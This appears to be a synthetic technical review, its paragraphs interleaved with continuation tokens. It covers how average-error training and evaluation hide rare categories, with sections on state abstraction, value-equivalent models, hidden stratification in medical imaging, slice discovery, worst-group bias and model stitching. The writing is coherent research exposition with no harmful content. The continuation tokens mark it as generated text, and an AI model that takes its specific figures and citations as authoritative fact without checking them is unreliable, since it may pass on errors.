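At $p=0.0005$ the true value is 0.4995, so the translated goal correctly prefers the right end. That preference becomes wrong when $p$ times the utility gap between the merged states (1001) exceeds the margin by which the translated goal prefers its choice (here 1). The average loss depends on $p$ but not on the gap or the margin, and even a limit on the error within the rare category, such as $L/p$, has to be multiplied by the gap.

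An agent that could recognise the flood would do better still, averaging 0.9995 at $p=0.0005$ by stepping away when the water came. Merging therefore lowers the average by about 0.5 per step, even where the recommendation to stand at the right end is correct.

De Blanc's criterion would rule out this exact map, because KL divergence is infinite when the approximation gives zero probability to something that happens, and the old model includes floods. A squared-error fit has no such safeguard. Even KL divergence gives little protection when it is weighted by frequency. Suppose $\varphi$ sends the new flooded state to the old flooded state with probability 0.01 and to the dry end otherwise. For an action that leaves the agent standing in the water, this adds $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ to the unweighted criterion but only 0.0046 after weighting by the frequency, 0.001. The flooded end then has a translated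 utility of about −9 instead of −1000.

### Why training frequencies may not hold

The 0.1% comes from the experience of the agent that collected the data. If that agent patrolled the whole corridor in dry weather, it would rarely have met a flood. An agent that follows the translated goal stands at the right end in all weather, so it would meet floods more often. Its actions could also cause floods. Suppose that opening a gate shortens the walk but floods the right end one time in ten. The translated goal gives the agent no reason to keep the gate shut, so $p$ rises to 0.1.

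Planning tends to make this worse, because a planner picks the option with the highest estimated value and so seeks out states that the translated goal overrates. If the goal underrates a state, the agent avoids it and only misses an opportunity.

Research on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it, has a formal version of this problem. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a known bound on how far a policy's value in a learned model, $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$, can be from its true value, $J_M(\pi)$:

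$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_M}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The model's error, $\epsilon_M$, is an average over the states that the data-collecting policy visited, while $\epsilon_\pi$, which measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, is a maximum over all states. So a low average error protects the agent only if it behaves almost as the old policy did in every state. Wei and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the usual purpose of learning, which is to improve on the old policy.

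Even the first term gives a weak guarantee when rewards can be large. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1000$ and an average error of 0.001, it allows a mistake of about 4,025 for an unchanged policy, whereas standing at a dry right end forever is worth 10. The actual mistake may be far smaller, but the average error cannot show that it is.

### The case for merging

A model should often merge rare categories. Planning and learning take more time and data as the number of states grows, and most differences between states don't matter to any of the agent's goals. A pigeon on a lamp post may be as rare in road images as a hazard sign, and a map that kept every rare category separate could not be small.

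*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives an example called Upworld. An agent in a grid with 10 rows and 4 columns can move left, right or up, and it earns a reward for reaching the top. Its column never matters, so merging each row into a single state cuts 40 states to 10 without losing anything. With a million columns, there would still be only 10 merged states.

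They also give a condition for safe merging. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Two states may merge only if

$$|Q^*(s_1,a)-Q^*(s_2,a)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The best policy in the merged model then loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the original one, from any starting state. This is a worst-case condition that applies to every merged pair, regardless of frequency. The reward of a merged state is a weighted average over its members, and the proof holds for any weights. In the flooded corridor, weights taken from the training data would give the merged right end −0.001, which is correct at a frequency of 0.001 but as wrong as before at 0.1. The condition avoids this error by forbidding the merge.

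We can call a distinction between two categories goal-relevant if, under a given goal, the optimal value of at least one action differs between them by more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. If only the goal passes through the map and the agent plans with the full new model, as in de Blanc's method, comparing the categories' utilities is enough. The distinction between dry and flooded ends is goal-relevant however rare floods are, but the distinction between the columns of Upworld is not. The definition is cautious, because two states can differ in value without the difference affecting any choice.

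But the guarantee is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound no longer limits the possible loss of reward once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$. That is 0.025 at the discount factor Abel and colleagues used, $\gamma = 0.95$. In a task where a taxi has to collect and deliver passengers, performance held up to about that point and then fell sharply. They explain that the agent can't earn any reward once merging removes information it needs to reach the goal. In a random environment with many near-optimal policies, performance declined gradually. They solved each problem in full before building its merged model, which is rarely possible for large problems.

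A stricter criterion, bisimulation, merges states only if they have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each merged group. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) notes that any such grouping has a counterpart based on $Q^*$ that is at least as coarse. The $Q^*$ grouping preserves only the optimal behaviour for one goal.

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) extends these ideas to neural networks that learn a compressed state by predicting rewards and the next compressed state. It warns that states with different values could be "collapsed to the same representation", and proves that this cannot happen if the largest prediction error over all states and actions is zero. But Gelada and colleagues cannot measure that maximum in large problems, where data from many regions is missing, so they train on the average error instead.

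The largest and average reward errors differ greatly in the flooded corridor. If one compressed state stands for both the dry and the flooded end, the largest reward error is at least 500.5, half the distance between 1 and −1000, regardless of how often the corridor floods. At $p=0.001$, the smallest possible average absolute error is 1.001, reached by predicting a reward of 1. This is still large compared with the usual reward of 1. An average can therefore reflect a rare state if it measures error in units of the goal, but it weights each state by its frequency in training.

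### Models that only have to get values right

Grimm and colleagues built a whole theory on that idea. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should not try to predict the world accurately but should spend its capacity on what planning needs. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, planning repeatedly computes

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

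which is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent if this update gives the same result in both, for every policy and function on a chosen list. Merging is harmless under this definition if it leaves those updates unchanged. The condition has to hold in every state, so it is a worst-case condition, but only for the goals and policies on the list. As the list grows, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one remains.

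Suppose the right end floods at the next step with probability 0.001, but the model assigns this a probability of 0.0001. The KL divergence is about 0.0014, which would add little to a standard loss. If $v$ gives 1 to the dry end and −1000 to the flooded one, the update at $\gamma=0.9$ is wrong by $0.9\times0.0009\times1001\approx0.81$, compared with a value of 1 for the dry end.

Grimm and colleagues also proved that the model with the best likelihood may not be value equivalent even when the model class contains one that is. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence produced better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when the models' transition matrices had limited rank. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of learning deliberate misspecification, which keeps the model right about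 values even when it is wrong about observations.

How well a requirement on a model's values protects a rare category depends on which policies the requirement covers. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) only requires the model to give each policy its correct long-run value. If the model does this for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the world. Leaving out a single policy can break this guarantee, since that policy may be the only optimal one.

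In practice the list is short and the loss is an average. The same paper analyses MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned its own model to play chess, Go and Atari games. Under some simplifications, MuZero's training reduces the value error for one policy, averaged over the states that policy visits. The proof assumes that MuZero's largest value error is at most a fixed multiple of its average (root-mean-square) error. If the error is confined to a state that gets 0.1% of visits, that multiple has to be about 32, and no finite multiple works for a state the policy never visits. Adding the values of past policies to the loss gave a small but significant improvement on 57 Atari games.

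*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model evaluated unseen policies poorly. MuZero partly compensates by steering its search towards actions its current policy favours, for which the model is more accurate.

### Good predictions and bad decisions

The mismatch also appears in experiments. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. On data that covered the whole range of states, the likelihood a model assigned to the data showed no clear relationship with the reward a controller earned by planning with that model.

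They then changed only the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while penalising any drop in likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. Most of the harm came from a small change in prediction at one critical moment. Because they searched for this damage deliberately, the result does not show how often ordinary training causes it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example closer to the hazard sign. A model with limited capacity may learn to predict the background of an image instead of a small moving object, because predicting the background reduces the average error more.

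As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues weighted training examples by their closeness to the best trajectory. This assumes that errors far from the states the task requires are harmless, and it still relies on an average, with new weights. The method helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and performance fell when the data lay too close to that trajectory. It is also poorly suited to rare dangers. The best trajectory avoids the flooded end, so floods get little weight, but the agent has to know about floods to avoid them.

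Whether the mismatch is worth fixing depends on how the agent will be used. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable for a single task, where the model needs to fit only the states the agent visits, but as critical to address when the environment changes.

Later methods address different parts of the problem. Wei and colleagues describe a loss that takes the worst case over possible value functions, so the stakes need not be known in advance, but it still averages over the states in the data. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, using a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. The policy then avoids states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. In the flooded corridor, this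 would keep the agent away from the gate only if the classifier could distinguish a flooded end from a dry one.

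## How have hidden subgroups been found behind good average scores?

The flooded corridor is invented, but medical imaging has well-documented real cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined networks that read X-rays and had good overall scores, and found that each did much worse on certain kinds of patient. They named the problem hidden stratification. It occurs when a dataset contains unrecognised subsets of cases, which may affect how a model trains, how well it seems to perform and what happens to patients. For example, a dataset may label both solid and subsolid tumours "lung cancer", although they look different.

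A hidden subgroup is a set of cases with no label of its own. Testing on fresh data does not reveal poor performance on the subgroup if the test labels don't mark it either, because larger subgroups dominate the average score. Serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so a network may do worst on the patients in most danger.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups. In schema completion, experts write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and label the test data with it. This gives clear figures for every subclass on the list but none for a subclass the experts forgot, and the labelling takes a lot of work. In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less work, but the person has to notice the pattern, which is hard when a subgroup has only a few cases. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups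 the inputs, usually by their activations, and a person inspects any group with a high error rate. This can find only subgroups that the activations separate.

### Three sets of X-rays

They applied the first two methods to three datasets. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the network detects. AUC is the probability that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

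| Dataset and task | Measure | Overall | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | Cervical fractures 0.911, subtle fractures 0.900 |
| MURA, abnormal bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware 0.98, degenerative joint disease 0.76 |
| CXR-14, collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain 0.94, without one 0.77 |

The hip network had an AUC of 0.994 and missed about 12 of 643 fractures. But about seven of the missed fractures were among the 81 cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because sensitivity for the rarest location (29 cases) was 0.957, not significantly below the overall sensitivity.

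In MURA the failing subgroup was the most common one, degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases. It is hard to see, and a radiologist who checked the original labels found that only 60% of these cases had been marked as abnormal. Metal hardware made up 11%, and the network recognised it easily because metal is the densest thing in an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this result matters to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

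A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes on collapsed lungs saw that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. The network therefore did best on patients who were already being treated. These patients made up about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set, so they accounted for most of its score.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected models to fail on subgroups with low prevalence, poor labels, subtle visual features or spurious correlates, and they found evidence for each. A spurious correlate is a feature that often accompanies the label without causing it, such as the drain.

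### Separating the causes

Images with a drain were more common than images without one, better labelled and easier to recognise, so the X-rays can't show how much each of these conditions contributes. The full version of the paper, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), added controlled tests on CIFAR-100 and its 20 groups of classes.

They trained a network on the group labels alone and measured its accuracy on each class. All classes were equally frequent, yet the worst class in a group could score more than 30 points below the group as a whole. When they shuffled the class labels within each group, so that each "class" was a random set of images, the variance between classes fell by 66% on average, so chance could account for about a third of the original variance.

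They then deleted 75% of the dolphin images from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the group that contains them fell from 69% to 65%. The same test on mountains lowered accuracy from 90% to 71% for the class and from 87% to 82% for its group. Wrong labels had a similar effect. When they gave 25% of the mountain images a random group label, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and five on their group. For dolphins, the drops were five points and two.

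The group scores changed noticeably only because each class made up a fifth of its group. A four-point fall in one group lowers the average over all 20 groups by 0.2 points.

Their attempt to find subgroups by algorithm had mixed results. They used k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, on the activations just before the network's final scores, and then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster had drains, so the clustering recovered the pattern the radiologist had found. It also separated out forests in CIFAR-100, which made up 36% of one cluster and 8% of the other. It failed in MURA, where the share of cases with degenerative disease was 12% in one cluster and 8% in the other. The method ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer, so it could not have isolated a category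 with only a few dozen test cases.

### Searching for subgroups automatically

Researchers now call these subgroups slices and the search for them slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the goal as finding a set of inputs whose average loss exceeds the average over all inputs by some margin, and whose members are similar enough for a person to see what they share. The search needs data the network was not trained on, because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few mistakes to group.

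In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) measured how often such a search succeeds. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had a dataset, a model and at least one known subgroup on which the model did badly. Some subgroups were rare (1% to 10% of their class), some lacked a feature that usually accompanied the label, and some had many wrong labels. A method succeeded if enough of the ten most typical members of a group it proposed belonged to the true subgroup.

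DOMINO succeeded in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods succeeded in no more than 23%. It represents each input with a network trained on pairs of images and text, which tends to place inputs with similar meanings close together. It then clusters the inputs using that representation, the prediction of the model being tested and the true label, so inputs that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way end up together. Finally, it looks for the phrase that best describes each cluster. This phrase was the subgroup's exact name in 35% of the cases.

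With a 36% success rate, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no subgroup is failing. Suppose a model is equally likely to have one failing subgroup or none, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability that a failing subgroup exists falls only from 50% to 39%. The test cases were also easier than finding a hazard sign in one respect, because even their rarest subgroups made up 1% of a class.

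Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, repeated the comparison on four image datasets with known failing subgroups. In Waterbirds, for example, a classifier has to tell land birds from water birds and tends to fail on birds photographed against the wrong background. For each true subgroup, they took the best-matching group that each method proposed. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of that group's ten most typical members that belonged to the true subgroup, and the second is the same percentage for the whole group.

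| Dataset | k-means | HiBug2 | DOMINO | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5 / 5 | 25 / 25 | 53 / 5 | 83 / 76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 20 / 20 | 60 / 58 | 61 / 49 | 84 / 66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 12 / 13 | 40 / 34 | 75 / 58 | 91 / 86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 5 / 5 | 55 / 55 | 44 / 14 | 100 / 95 |

GEORGE, which clusters a network's activations within each class, scored between 33 and 64 on the first measure. DOMINO's result on Waterbirds depended heavily on the measure. Half of the ten most typical images in the group it found belonged to the hidden subgroup, but only 5% of the whole group did. Someone who looked at those ten images might guess the problem correctly, but an accuracy computed on the whole group would mostly describe other birds.

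CB-SLICE's scores are high partly because it was given more information. It works only on networks that first predict a list of human-chosen concepts, such as wing colour or background, and then predict the label from those concepts. In each dataset, the list included the property that defines the failing subgroups, such as the background in Waterbirds. The method had to find which listed concepts mattered, but it did not have to discover a property missing from the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well when the list is incomplete.

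CB-SLICE also found failures that nobody had planted. In MNIST-Sum, where the label is the sum of two handwritten digits, the network often read a 3 on the right as a 2. CB-SLICE can also distinguish cases where the network gets a concept wrong from cases where it gets every concept right but still gives the wrong label, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. The second kind of failure matches the pattern in which a sender encodes a distinction but the receiver does not react to it.

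### DOMINO on planted and real subgroups

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested subgroup discovery for monitoring medical classifiers. They removed the true labels from DOMINO's clustering so it could run on new, unlabelled cases. The clustering still used the classifier's predictions, and they still needed labels to measure each group's accuracy.

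The synthetic test used chest X-rays with two added marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of images with the disease, and on correspondingly fewer images without it. In the test data, both marks were independent of the disease. The lines served as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Splitting the test images by the lines showed a gap in accuracy but missed the much larger gap that the tag caused. DOMINO received neither annotation and found groups whose accuracy was close to that of the hidden subgroups.

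DOMINO then found weak groups in two real image collections to which nothing had been added. On 22,281 chest X-rays, where the classifier had to recognise an enlarged heart, it consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were near 90%. Splitting the same images by recorded attributes such as sex, age or other diseases revealed no group that low. On 68,496 images of skin lesions, it found a group of 738 with 5% accuracy.

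Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so at least about 680 of the mistakes must have been false alarms. The clustering uses the classifier's predictions, and very few lesions are malignant, so the group may just be the images that the classifier wrongly called malignant. Such a cluster is worth knowing about, but it need not be a distinct kind of lesion.

The groups of skin lesions lined up with visible traits such as colour and area. They did not line up well with patient sex in either collection, so the search does not replace a direct check of recorded patient groups. Nobody has a list of the true failing subgroups in real data, so the number DOMINO missed is unknown.

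*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence that models that do badly on a discovered group often do not do badly on the whole category it seems to represent. The evidence comes from *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which tested DOMINO and one other method with human participants. For example, if a program returns 30 misread images that all show snow, the model may still read most snowy images correctly, because the program picked these 30 partly for being wrong. A discovered group is therefore best treated as a hypothesis and checked on a fresh sample of the whole category.

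Overlap between subgroups is another source of error. Women of different ages differ in breast density, so a performance gap between age groups may come from density rather than age. After accounting for such overlaps in mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, a subtle change in the pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed case. Neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed cases, though density did affect false alarms.

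### How many cases a test needs

If someone already suspects a category, they can test it directly. Suppose a network handles $n$ hazard signs drawn at random and gets all of them right. If its true error rate on hazard signs were 5% or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most $0.95^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, that chance has to be no more than 0.05:

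$$0.95^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4.$$

The test needs 59 cases with no failures, or 93 cases if one fails. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 cases with no failures. Testing 100 categories at the original bound, with 95% confidence in all of them together, takes 149 cases of each with no failures.

These numbers are small, but the cases are hard to find. If a category makes up one input in 10,000, a random sample needs about 590,000 inputs to include 59 of them on average, and about 720,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least 59. A test set the size of the chest X-ray one, with 22,281 inputs, would contain about two on average and would have an 11% chance of containing none.

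Someone also has to recognise the 59 cases among the rest. Searching for them deliberately takes far less work, but the search may favour easy examples. A search for hazard signs will tend to return large, clear ones, and the bound then applies only to large, clear signs.

### Why the worst group's score is unreliable

Worst-group performance, the score of the category that does worst, is biased and noisy when categories are small, although it seems the natural replacement for the average. As an example of the noise, the network that read hip X-rays missed about four of 38 subtle fractures, a miss rate of 10.5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 25%.

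The bias comes from taking a minimum. If a network is exactly 80% accurate on each of 100 categories and the test has 50 cases of each, some categories will score above 80% by luck and others below. On average, the lowest of the 100 scores will be about 65% and the highest about 93%, a gap of 28 points even though the network is equally accurate on every category.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups. Every common fairness measure that summarizes differences between groups came out too large on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A comparison of languages could therefore show a larger disparity than a comparison of ages simply because there are more languages than age bands.

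They worked out a correction for one summary, the variance between groups. If $Y_k$ is the measured score of group $k$, $\mu_k$ its true score and $\sigma_k$ the standard error of the measurement, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y)]=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2.$$

The second term is pure noise, so one can estimate and subtract it. Confidence intervals need a further correction because they are usually made by resampling the data, which adds more noise. In simulations where all groups were truly equal, none of 1,000 ordinary resampled intervals contained the true variance, while the fully corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

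Lum and colleagues then tested a classifier that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. In the uncorrected figures, the share of high earners that the classifier identified differed clearly by race and by age. After correction, the data were also consistent with no difference. The corrected variance does not show which group is worst, so it can't replace a test of a particular category.

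Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, encountered the same problem in image classification. They redrew photographs in different visual styles and treated each pairing of a class with a style as a group, so $K$ classes and $K$ styles give $K^2$ groups. On two of their smaller datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero as $K$ rose. Their formula approximates the expected lowest group score as $\sqrt{2\ln K^2}$ standard deviations below the mean, or 3.5 for 400 groups. The exact figure for independent, normally distributed scores is about 3.0.

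Part of that drop is real, because with more groups there is a better chance that one of them is truly hard. But the noise affects which model people choose, so Mussard and colleagues tried choosing by the average of the three worst groups instead. With eight classes and eight styles, this gave better final worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst group on five of six datasets, though some differences were within the margin of error. On the bird images, accuracy on the worst group rose from 84% to 94%. With four classes and four styles, the results were evenly split. The average of three is steadier, but it can hide one group's failure, so scores of 0%, 90% and 90% would average 60%.

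A simpler remedy is to pick the worst category using one half of the test data and score it on the other half. The selection doesn't bias the second score, but that score is based on half as many cases. The same noise affects training methods that target the worst group, such as group distributionally robust optimisation.

### From classifiers to maps

The same sample sizes apply to maps, and the minimum has the same bias. At one hazard sign per 1,000 images, a random sample needs about 59,000 images to include 59 signs.

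The search methods are harder to apply to learned maps, because the studies here all used labels to score the classifier, and a map fitted by direct matching may have no labels. But if the receiver's original network can still run on the same inputs, one can search for groups of inputs on which its output differs from the joined network's. This comparison misses any mistake that both networks make. It may also be impractical when the inputs have changed, as when the driving system went from four cameras to six.

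The clustering also has to use the sender's activations, the receiver's original ones or, as Bissoto and colleagues did, those of an independent network. If the map has erased a category, clustering the mapped activations can't separate it from its neighbours, and if the map has attenuated it, the clusters will probably reflect larger differences instead.

Even without clustering, the errors on single inputs can reveal a subgroup that the average error hides. In the least-squares example with a ridge penalty of 0.1, the squared error is about 0.8 on a common image but about 8.4 on a hazard-sign image, so sorting the inputs by error would put the hazard signs at the top. This works because the receiver's original activations separate hazard signs from everything else; otherwise, a hazard sign would have the same small error as any other image.

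## Does high stitching accuracy show that distinctions survived?

Researchers usually test a map between two networks by measuring the joined network's accuracy on new data. High accuracy shows that the sender's activations hold enough information to separate the categories in that test. Researchers disagree about whether it also shows, for example, that the two networks rely on the same features of an image. The disagreement matters for categories that are rare in the test or absent from it.

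### The case for yes

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching to test whether two networks' representations are equivalent up to a simple transformation, and Bansal et al. and Csiszárik et al. used it to measure similarity. They reason that the receiver's layers were trained on one kind of activation and can't adjust to another, and that the affine map between the networks is too simple to compute much itself. So if the joined network scores nearly as well as the receiver's original network, the sender must supply what the receiver needs in almost the right form. On this view, two networks with the same design but very different internal representations would fail to stitch.

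Networks that learn the same task from different random starts, or with different training objectives, stitch well. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stitching in earlier work typically lost 0 to 10% of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues took such results as support for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) adds some theoretical support by bounding a stitched network's error by how similarly the two representations arrange the same inputs.

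If the joined network tells ten classes apart on new images, the sender's activations must distinguish them too, because by the data processing inequality neither the map nor the receiver can add information about an image's category. But a drop of a few points in accuracy could fall mostly on one class. With ten equally common classes, a ten-point drop could mean that the joined network misses one class entirely, and a two-point drop could mean that it misses a fifth of the images in one class.

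### Stitching large image networks

Mai and colleagues tested whether stitching still works between networks trained very differently. They used vision foundation models, which are large image networks trained on huge general collections and reused for many tasks. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SigLIP2 learned from images paired with text. The map was a small two-layer network instead of an affine layer, and they trained it on data from the new task.

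That is a problem for the comparison, because the map might raise the score by adapting to the new task, regardless of what the sender supplies. As a control, they inserted the same map at the same place inside a single network, so that its early layers fed its own later layers. The table gives percentage accuracy on satellite images for cuts after three of the 24 layers.

| Sender → receiver | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
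|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 (control) | 41.5 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 (control) | 50.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

The mixed networks beat both controls in 16 of 18 comparisons across three classification datasets. Mai and colleagues conclude that the two networks hold complementary information and that stitching can combine it.

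They also trained maps without labels on 1.1 million general images, training them only to make the joined network reproduce the receiver's final features. A classifier on top of the joined network reached 53.8% accuracy on the satellite images, compared with 54.7% when the map was trained on satellite images. A map that had only learned the task would not have transferred so well, so this is good evidence that the map captures a general correspondence between the two networks.

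Stitching can also expose missing information. When CLIP, an older and weaker network, was the sender, the joined network beat CLIP but fell short of the stronger receiver. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP's early layers had discarded details that the receiver could not recover. CLIP did well as a receiver, which fits that explanation. In both cases the score is an average over all test images, so missing information noticeably lowers the score only if it affects enough of them.

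### A missing distinction that affects 0.6% of cases

Rai and Ganguly (2026) come closest to tracing a stitched network's errors to a rare category, in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*. They worked with jets, the narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A jet tagger classifies jets by what produced them, in this case a top quark or something more ordinary, which physicists call background.

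Rai and Ganguly compared two networks of the same design. The Particle Transformer (ParT) reads every particle in the jet, while Lund-ParT reads a summary that follows only the harder branch each time the jet splits. An average background jet has 43.3 particles, but the summary contains only 12.6 splittings. The researchers therefore knew in advance that Lund-ParT lacked information and could check whether stitching gave the right diagnosis.

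The two scores were AUC, with top jets as the positive cases, and background rejection. Background rejection is the total number of background jets divided by the number the network wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept half the top jets.

| Network | AUC | Background rejection |
|---|---|---|
| ParT alone | 0.984 | 291 |
| Lund-ParT alone | 0.976 | 136 |
| Lund-ParT → ParT | about 0.975 | 128 to 136 |
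| Lund-ParT → Lund-ParT (control) | about 0.975 | 120 to 134 |

The ranges cover five cuts at different depths. ParT's later layers performed about as well on the summary as Lund-ParT's own later layers did, which points to the sender as the source of the shortfall. This conclusion is better supported for the deep cuts than for the shallow ones, because the map passes on only a single vector for the whole jet, and that alone reduces rejection. ParT stitched to itself kept 93% of its rejection at the deepest cut but only 29% at the shallowest. The latter is a rejection of about 84, lower than with Lund-ParT as the sender.

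The joined network's AUC stayed within 1% of ParT's at every cut, but its rejection was less than half of ParT's. To find out why, Rai and Ganguly listed the background jets that ParT rejected and the joined network accepted. At the shallowest cut there were 557, or 0.6% of those that ParT rejected. Their average mass was 180 GeV, close to the mass of a top quark, against 95 GeV for background jets in general. They also had more particles than usual (67 against 43) but fewer recorded splittings (11.3 against 12.6), so more of their structure lay on the branches that the summary leaves out.

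AUC averages over all pairs of a top jet and a background jet. If 557 of the roughly 101,000 background jets (0.6%) moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUC would fall by at most 0.006. Rejection depends only on the background jets that the classifier accepts. ParT alone accepted 310, and the joined network accepted about 760, so the same 557 jets more than doubled the count.

The choice of score affected training too. Rai and Ganguly left out a sixth cut, partly because two of its four set-ups lost about half their rejection while AUC moved by less than 0.005. Training stopped at the point with the best AUC, so the stopping rule could not account for the drop in rejection. A rare category can disappear in the same way whenever researchers use an average score to choose which version of a map to keep.

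When Rai and Ganguly rebuilt Lund-ParT to read every splitting, its own rejection rose to 248. Stitched into ParT at the deepest of the five cuts, it reached 242, and the number of wrongly accepted jets fell from 515 to 177. The repair supports the diagnosis, but they had removed the missing information from the sender themselves, so the experiment does not show how often a map loses information that the sender still has. They also selected the 557 jets because the two networks disagreed on them, so the errors on these jets do not give the error rate on all heavy jets. On a second task, telling quark jets from gluon jets, the results at most cuts varied too much between random starts to compare depths.

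### Colour, shape and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu argue in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) that a successful stitch does not show that two networks use the same information. They trained image classifiers on coloured versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one version, each digit had its own background colour, for example red behind every 0 and green behind every 1. In another, the colours were random and the label was the digit, so a network had to learn shape. In a third, the digits were random and the label was the colour.

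They then joined a colour-trained sender to a digit-trained receiver and trained the map on the version of the data in which colour and digit always matched. The joined network scored higher than the digit-trained receiver had by itself, at every cut they tried. By the usual standard the two networks were compatible, although one had learned to classify by colour and the other by shape.

The sender might still have carried unused information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour, which contain no digit shapes, and joined it to a receiver that was trained on greyscale digits and scored 99.0% on that task. With the colour patches as input, the joined network scored 100% at every cut.

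The same paper also tested stitching without a sender. It used 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class, in place of a sender's activations. These stitched successfully into a digit-trained receiver. Stitching them into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also worked, but only at later cuts. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest cuts, 96.6% at the next and 100% after that, compared with the network's 76.1% on real photographs.

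In another experiment they stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so the map had to make the receiver answer "8" when the image showed a 7. This worked well, especially at the later cuts. The map moved each category to the place the receiver used for a different one, and accuracy was as high as without the shift.

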